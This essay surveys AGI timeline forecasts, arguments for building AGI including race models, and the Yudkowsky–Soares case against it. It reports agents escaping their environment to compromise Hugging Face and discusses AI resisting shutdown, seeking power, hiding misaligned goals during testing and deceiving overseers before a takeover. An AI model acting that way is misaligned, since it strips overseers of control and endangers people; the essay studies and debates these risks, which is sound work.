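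The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the test were still hard enough to separate the models, and for many of the longest tasks METR had only guessed how long a person would need. METR staff described the same problem in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

To turn task length into a date, a forecaster has to decide what length would count as success. If models can now handle tasks of length *H*, the target is *H*\*, and the length doubles every *d* months, the wait is *d* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*) months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a more elaborate model around this idea. The model's first target was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers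 than stop using AI for coding.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the required task length from three years of human work to one, and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the simple formula, the first change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and the second removes another year if eight doublings remain. The new data justified a shorter doubling time, but he reduced the required task length on judgement, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

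Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They also say that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, and this assumption can outweigh the data. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so any target, however absurd, is reached within three and a half years. In August the group added two other ways of setting the target, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

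### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest change in forecasts in 2026 came from evidence gathered inside an AI company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees to find out whether AI was already speeding up AI research. If it was, extending past trends would give dates that were too late.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to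 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

Other analyses of the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and AI does best on well-specified tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

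Much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of that evidence. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's own announcement would, because METR took no payment and disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

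Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software requires both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by *k* multiplies software progress by only √*k*, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses that AI is now making each researcher about ten times as fast.

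Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12, which seems to support her. But staff reports are poor evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

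If this speed-up turns into full recursive self-improvement, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Continued acceleration depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and one year of data from one company is too little to tell.

### Sceptics of early dates

In April 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published an interview titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded a company to automate work. Erdil expected AI to be able to fully replace a remote worker around 2045. They doubted that AI could speed up its own development very much, because research needs large experiments as well as clever researchers, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same computers.

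METR thinks AI has probably doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computing power, which would be impossible if experiments were a hard limit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of possible bottlenecks, so Erdil can't examine the evidence that could best answer his argument.

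In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to unfold over decades. They argue that a new method has to be made into a reliable product, that people and organisations then have to change how they work, and that there are limits to how fast each stage can happen. They also warn that benchmarks exaggerate how useful a model is, since passing the bar exam doesn't show that it can do a lawyer's job.

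Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or building sites by 2028. That argument is much weaker for AI research, where the companies developing the models are also their keenest users and face few outside obstacles. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that most of the disagreement is now about how quickly AGI would change the world. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI might be "plausibly as soon as 20 years" away or more than a century. Today, even people who worry little about catastrophe often expect AGI in five or ten years, but think it will change the physical world slowly.

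### Where the estimates stand

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the AI Futures Project's dates much earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

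Lifland and colleagues checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027, but that result is hard to interpret. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure they infer from METR's estimate. They got the February 2027 date by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's figures. Since the model did so badly on November, its predictions for later dates may also be wrong, and they admit they could not establish why it failed.

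The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects rapid progress and fears it, but he thinks these forecasts are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although the title of an earlier Patel piece put AGI 30 years away.

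| Source | When made | What it forecasts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
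| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

The definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The last three forecasts in the table are about software, and the panel's definition also leaves out physical work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that a change of definition can easily double or triple a median when the forecaster expects AGI within a few years. That could turn two years into six, but not into 24.

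The best support for an estimate of "20 to 30 years" is that the expert panel's median falls between 2046 and 2056, the range the estimate implies today. But panels like this one have recently underestimated the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they had promised in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

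Sceptics are right that "20 to 30 years" never had sound support. In 2012 it came from opinion polls and a forecasting habit that went back to the 1950s. "2027" also lacks sound support, because it depends heavily on one year of progress at one company. The longer estimate is weaker, though. Almost every recent surprise has been that progress was faster than expected, and anyone who plans on having at least 20 years is relying on the forecasters with the worst recent record. On a fair reading, the evidence supports a substantial chance of AGI within a few years, but not a precise date.

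### What sound backing would require

A forecast needs a definition that lets people agree afterwards whether it came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, forecast "AGI 2027" without one. Lee points out that this is odd, because the report scores its own earlier predictions quite strictly. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It called a prediction right only if every condition in it held, which nobody will be able to check for the AGI forecast.

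A forecast also needs predictions that people can check long before the final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticised Anthropic for leaving these out. Its author gave the company some credit for naming a date at all, put the chance of it coming true at about 6%, and set out what progress would have to look like along the way if Anthropic were right. Such predictions can reveal early on that a forecast is too low as well as too high. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because he had given a number, he could see within months that METR's estimate was well above it.

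Last, forecasters need a track record on similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. That is encouraging for forecasts one year ahead on existing tests, but it is much weaker evidence that forecasters can predict when a machine will be able to do most cognitive work, for which nobody has a scored record. The AI Futures Project at least published probabilities precise enough for its own members to show in November that their August model had failed. By January 2028 it will be clear whether its new forecast has failed too. The panel's median of 2050 will take decades to check unless the panellists also say what they expect to see by 2030.

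## The case for building AGI

If AGI may be only a few years away, the people developing it should be able to explain why they are building it. Most of their explanations rely on three arguments: that AGI would bring enormous benefits, that people will need it to defend themselves against other AI, and that someone worse will build it if the current developers don't. These arguments support different conclusions. Someone who cares only about the benefits could wait 30 years for them, but someone worried about a rival might want to build AGI first even if they think it is a terrible idea.

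### Medicine, science and growth

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He argues that very capable AI would multiply the rate of discovery in biology, that treatments would soon follow, and that most people would eventually get them. If all of that is true, AI could end most disease within a decade or so, which is a strong reason to build it.

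Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more general economic argument in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence might cost ten times as much as the last. That would normally be a reason to stop spending at some point, but he also claimed that the value of intelligence to society grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. If so, each step will eventually be worth more than ten times as much as the one before, which would justify further spending. The argument depends entirely on this claim about value, for which Altman gave no measurements.

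Amodei imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for days or weeks without help, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the sense used here, so much of the benefit he promises may require systems well beyond AGI.

He observes that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope, have driven much of the progress in biology. They let biologists measure or change living things more precisely. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. Ten a year for five to ten years is 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. This is the basis for his best-known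 prediction, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten.

The tenfold figure is a guess, which he supports by arguing that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, and some come much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. A shortage of talent doesn't explain that whole delay, though, because biologists first had to confirm by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, which they did only in 2007.

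Experiments also take time. Suppose half of the time needed to develop a treatment is spent waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI does the other half ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before. Amodei accepts that some of this delay is unavoidable, but suggests running many projects at once. A thousand five-year projects run in parallel would produce a thousand results after five years. That works if the projects don't depend on each other's results, and he thinks most of the big discoveries are independent in this way. It works less well for drugs against ageing, which could take decades to test unless researchers find an early sign that a drug is working.

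He has a good answer to the objection that clinical trials would delay new treatments. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any effect. The mRNA vaccines for Covid worked very well and were approved in nine months.

If he is right, people could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and live to 150. He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a person would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, and longer once population growth is included.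 He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

Amodei says he is describing what might happen "if everything goes right", and that he could easily be wrong. His essay describes the possible benefits of AGI, but anyone deciding whether to build it also needs to know how likely they are. The mathematical results of 2026 make them somewhat more likely, since proving unsolved theorems is part of his definition of powerful AI. The results are weaker evidence about medicine, because medical research, unlike mathematics, involves waiting for cells to grow.

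### What AI has done for the economy so far

The five to ten years in Amodei's prediction begin only when powerful AI exists, so economic data can't refute it yet. The data do show that very little of the promised benefit has arrived.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the US Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the data centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, it was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1% of GDP went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The figure was about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

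These numbers measure the effect of spending on AI, not how useful AI is. The data centres would have added the same 0.3% even if nobody had switched them on. Furman deliberately left out any gains in worker productivity. He thinks such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had causes that predated generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover Astra.

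Investors expect much more. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the data centre boom will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of US GDP a year. That shows how much money people are willing to bet, but many investors who bet heavily on railways and telecoms lost their money.

The best defence of the benefits is that economists have underestimated new technology before. Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. America was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology, and later studies found that households gained a lot from internet access and online shopping. Small effects in 2026 are therefore compatible with large ones later. But the internet took decades to change how people worked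 and shopped, which counts against Amodei's timetable. Anyone who explains today's weak figures by saying that technology spreads slowly needs to explain why AGI would spread fast enough to transform medicine and end poverty within ten years.

### Whether narrower AI would do

Even if AI could bring all these benefits, we might not need AGI to get them. One of Amodei's examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. It can't draft a contract or plan a cyberattack, and he calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think it plausible that several narrow, superhuman systems could together bring economic benefits similar to AGI's.

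Amodei replies that people who think of AI as a tool for analysing data miss most of its value. Biologists are short of good data, and a better tool for analysing bad data won't help much. He wants a "virtual biologist" that chooses which experiments to run, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring things, none of which AlphaFold can do. If he is right that skilled researchers are the bottleneck, narrow tools will speed up biology only as far as human biologists can make use of them.

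This is a good argument for AI that can do all of a biologist's work, but that is much less than most cognitive work. A virtual biologist doesn't need to know how to run a company, persuade voters or design its own successor. But nobody has built one separately, and the systems closest to it are general models, because training on everything has worked better than training on one subject. The benefits argument therefore gives some support to general AI as the quickest known way to build a virtual biologist, though it doesn't show that it is the only way. It doesn't support making AI better at AI research or hacking, except where biology needs the same skills.

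The benefits argument also leaves open when to build AGI. A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 online essay, wrote that the upside "isn't going anywhere" and would still be there in 20 years, when people might know how to get it safely. But many people alive today would die before then. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk people alive today should accept for the chance of a much longer life. Still, the harm of waiting has to be weighed against whatever safety would be gained. On its own, the promise of cures justifies building AGI at some point, and it applies equally to any developer.

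### Defence against other AI

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. He argues that AI will soon be able to do great harm, whether on someone's orders or in pursuit of its own objectives, and that only powerful, aligned AI will be able to stop it. On this reasoning, developers should keep building more powerful systems and use them for protection.

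The danger Pachocki describes is real. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he expects agents to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. He also mentions engineered pathogens. Axios reported that his colleague Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

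It is less clear that smarter models are the remedy. For computer security, he says there is a narrow window to use "the best available models" to protect critical systems. Those models already exist, so giving them to the people who run hospitals and power grids before attackers get anything as good doesn't require training a better one. If attackers are always six months behind, defenders have six months to find and repair the flaws that a given model can find. Training the next model doesn't give them more time to fix those flaws. It also starts another six-month countdown on a new set, so defenders need the next model only if attackers will get one like it anyway.

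Time in the laboratory matters more with pathogens. An attacker needs one design that works, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. AI might design the vaccine in an afternoon, but the rest would still take months for the reasons Amodei gives. Earlier detection and better air filtration might help more than a smarter model.

The argument also becomes circular when every leading company relies on it, since it recommends building powerful AI because of the danger from powerful AI. Each new model is then a defence for the company that trained it and a threat to all the others, so there is always a reason to train another. The argument isn't circular for a single company. OpenAI can't get rid of its competitors' models, and people can already download some capable ones and remove their safeguards, so some need for defence would remain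 even if OpenAI stopped tomorrow.

The companies' own systems are also part of the threat. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development in response.

The weakest premise is that the defensive AI will be aligned, which is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed. If a company can't be sure that its most powerful system is aligned, it can't safely put that system in charge of protecting the power grid. Pachocki seems to see the problem, because he adds that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that racing at all costs seems absurd given the stakes.

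With that limit, the argument is reasonable but much more modest. It supports giving defenders the best existing models first, and training stronger models when there is good evidence that attackers will soon have them and that developers can control the ones they train. That could justify building some systems now, but not pursuing superintelligence as fast as possible.

### The race

The shortest version of the race argument is Bessent's claim that the US can't pause because China won't. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". The argument assumes that China will carry on whatever the US does, that it would be much worse for China to build AGI first, and that the US can win the race without creating an even greater danger on the way. If all three assumptions are true, the US should build AGI first.

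Amodei holds a version of this view. *Machines of Loving Grace* recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead by scaling quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from 2026, he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He writes that AI is too simple to build for a halt to work, and that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Companies reason about each other in a similar way. According to Pachocki, OpenAI concentrated on scaling because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI did to the world.

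The evidence that China would carry on regardless is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". However, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That roadmap is not government policy, though the American race also began with companies. Bessent may be right about what China would do, but he stated it as a fact, and nobody has tested it by offering to stop.

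### A model of the race

The assumption researchers have studied most carefully is that a country or company can race without adding much danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

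Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

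*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Now let *µ* be 2 and *e* be 1. With two teams, *s* is 2/2 = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, *s* is 2/5, and the risk is 60%. More rivals raise the risk because each of the five teams expects to lose four times out of five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Information about capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know these figures. The weaker team can't win unless it cuts its precautions, and since it regards losing as no better than a disaster, it is willing to cut them to zero, which gives it a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team can maintain a safety level of only about 0.3, so it wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team had known the capabilities, both would have chosen complete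 safety.

Averaging over all possible capabilities, Armstrong and his co-authors' formulas give these risks for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. With more teams, a very strong team is more likely to win, and strong teams take fewer risks. With *µ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Reducing enmity lowers the risk whenever it is above zero. In the example with five teams and no information, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

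The model is too simple to give real probabilities. Its most unrealistic assumption is that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe at any speed, so the model is probably too optimistic. It also leaves out the possibility that everyone agrees to stop.

Even so, it exposes a problem for anyone who joins the race in order to be the careful one, because they add another competitor and then face the same pressure as everyone else. A team that refuses to cut its precautions wins only if its lead is large enough to offset the delay they cause. Anthropic, for example, has revised its pledge to delay dangerous models, which no longer holds if the company believes it has lost a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In the same article, Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of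 Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, blames the companies for the race. He says they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law but chose to stall regulation.

### Whether racing creates the danger

Katzke and Futerman make a stronger objection, granting the assumptions behind the race and arguing that they make racing disastrous. Supporters of the race want the US to win because they think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. If that is true, China has every reason to think so too. It could not stand by while the US approached such a weapon, and might attack the data centres before the US succeeded. The US could try to hide its progress, but a project that size would be hard to conceal. China could keep up by stealing the work if its spies got in, and would have more reason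 to use force if they couldn't.

Superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that nobody else could catch up. At that speed, its developers would have very little time to learn how to control it, so they would be more likely to lose control of something stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold that power over their own country as well, which weakens the case for building it to protect democracy.

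If superintelligence instead arrives gradually and other countries can keep up, war and loss of control are less likely, but so is the catastrophe that advocates of racing expect from coming second. In both cases, the case for racing is weaker than it first appears.

A country might still race out of fear. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US holds back. The government considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead. But the 20% depends partly on what the US does. If an agreement with inspections could bring that chance below 10%, the same government should hold back.

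Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 10 is better than 2. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, since 1 is better than 0. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

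Whether the real situation is like this depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this comparison. Each of two states can pause, which is slow but safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. In a simplified version, the states are equally matched and each thinks coming second is worth nothing. If both pause, each has a half chance of getting there first, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it is sure to get there first, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing is then better only if *C* is below about 2.3. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good should therefore prefer to pause, provided the other side does. If the other side races, pausing doesn't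 remove the 15% risk and gives up any chance of winning, so racing is better however large *C* is.

The full model also has less hopeful outcomes. When the states are nearly tied and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. So a country that is ahead can't assume that others will pause if it does.

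Bessent still has a respectable argument if China really won't stop, because a trust dilemma doesn't require anyone to pause alone. But changing what each side expects of the other would be worth more than winning, so he can't treat China's behaviour as settled. Katzke and Futerman are too confident that this would be easy to arrange. They wrote in 2024 that inspectors could readily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it wouldn't form part of the ordinary economy. By 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were also selling AI to the public, and a data centre full of chips looks much the same whether it is working on superintelligence or a civilian product.

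Even if every premise of the race argument were true, it would justify only building AGI before a dangerous rival does, and only while that rival was close behind. It would give no reason to think the world is better off with AGI, and a country with a comfortable lead should use that lead to work on safety. In 2023, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asked companies that rely on this argument to say publicly that they wish they didn't have to build AGI, and to name the specific, verifiable observations that would make them strongly consider stopping. For Bessent, an obvious one would be inspectors confirming that China had stopped.

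## The case against building AGI

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would be fatal even if a single careful country built it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has become the best-known case against AGI, though it isn't strictly about AGI. Kraus notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term because people disagree so much about what it means. They object to machines far cleverer than any person, so their argument counts against AGI only if AGI leads to such machines, as some heads of AI companies openly intend it to.

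### Loss of control

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which Muehlhauser led in 2012 under its old name, the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the premise that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Training sets a model's numbers automatically, so nobody can look at them and work out what the model will do in a new situation. Plenty of evidence supports this premise, and Pachocki describes OpenAI's models in much the same way.

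They also expect a superintelligence to have goals, though not necessarily feelings. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a goal in this sense because it looks for another way to win whenever its opponent blocks the first. MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the institute's position, argues that any system able to complete long projects needs the same persistence, since unexpected obstacles will keep disrupting its plans.

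The next claim is that training won't reliably give the system the goals its developers want, and the book relies heavily on evolution to support it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, points out that squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, without planning for winter. People similarly evolved a liking for sweet food instead of a concern for nutrition, which served them well until they invented junk food. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the supplement, gives the example of birth control. Evolution favoured people who wanted sex, and people eventually became clever enough to have it without having children.

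Analogies like these can suggest a danger but can't show how likely it is. *IABIED Book Review* describes better evidence from a 2022 experiment, which the book apparently leaves out. Researchers trained an AI to play the video game CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the AI couldn't learn from the rewards which one mattered.

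The obvious remedy is to move the coin around during training. Doing the equivalent for seizing power is much harder, because developers would have to give an AI real opportunities to take over and penalise it for using them. Fake opportunities would work only on an AI that couldn't tell they were fake.

Critics of the evolution analogy rightly note that evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, while training rewards a system for predicting text, answering questions and following instructions. *The Resource Frame* argues that training therefore creates no basic drive for self-preservation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison. He expects that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would probably work across the present range of human behaviour, but might fail far beyond human ability. Breeding is also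 only an analogy, but if it holds, it is fairly reassuring about AGI and much less so about superintelligence.

MIRI's argument doesn't require an AI to have a survival instinct, however. By the reasoning Muehlhauser took from Bostrom, an AI would resist being switched off for the same reason it would protect its goals. It would also seek resources, because they help with almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking and present it as depending on certain assumptions. People would be in the way of even an AI that didn't hate them, because they use land and energy and could build a rival AI. Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would gain by trading with people, as rich countries gain by trading with poor ones. MIRI answers that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars.

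Whether an AI would try to seize power depends largely on its preferences. An AI that aims to get as much of something as possible can always use more resources, such as another power station, unlike one that only aims to finish this week's accounts. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, suggests that even a misaligned AI might be cautious enough to prefer a safe deal with people to a risky coup. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a coup may be the safer choice for the AI, since people might otherwise build a more aggressive AI. He also doubts that an AI would keep its side of the deal once it could seize power successfully.

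A hostile superintelligence would also not be certain to win. MIRI compares it to a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, fitting almost 200 years of thinking into a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow these scientists down but expects they would need few. Kraus is less sure that the superintelligence would win, because better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block some routes of attack, and other AI systems might help people resist.

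Marcus complained in his review that the book's takeover story depends on so many unlikely events that the odds against it must be enormous. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that the AI in the story tries several plans and has others in reserve. Multiplying the probabilities of every step together therefore understates the danger. If each of ten independent plans had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But this calculation overstates the danger, because the plans wouldn't be independent and the first failure could put everyone on guard.

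### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic partly because they think people would get only one try at building AGI safely. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. MIRI adds that a misaligned AI would have every reason to behave well until it could overpower people, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period. He expects a series of AI systems, first slightly below human level, then at it, then slightly above, with people using each one to help align or control the next. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all this work, including the work AI does, won't be enough.

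Bensinger replied with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is large enough for a coup, and the general's loyalty before that day is poor evidence of what he will do afterwards. Bensinger also expects little help with alignment from AI assistants. He thinks some will be no more able than people to solve it, some will give confident but wrong answers, and those clever enough to solve it may also be able to deceive the people they work for.

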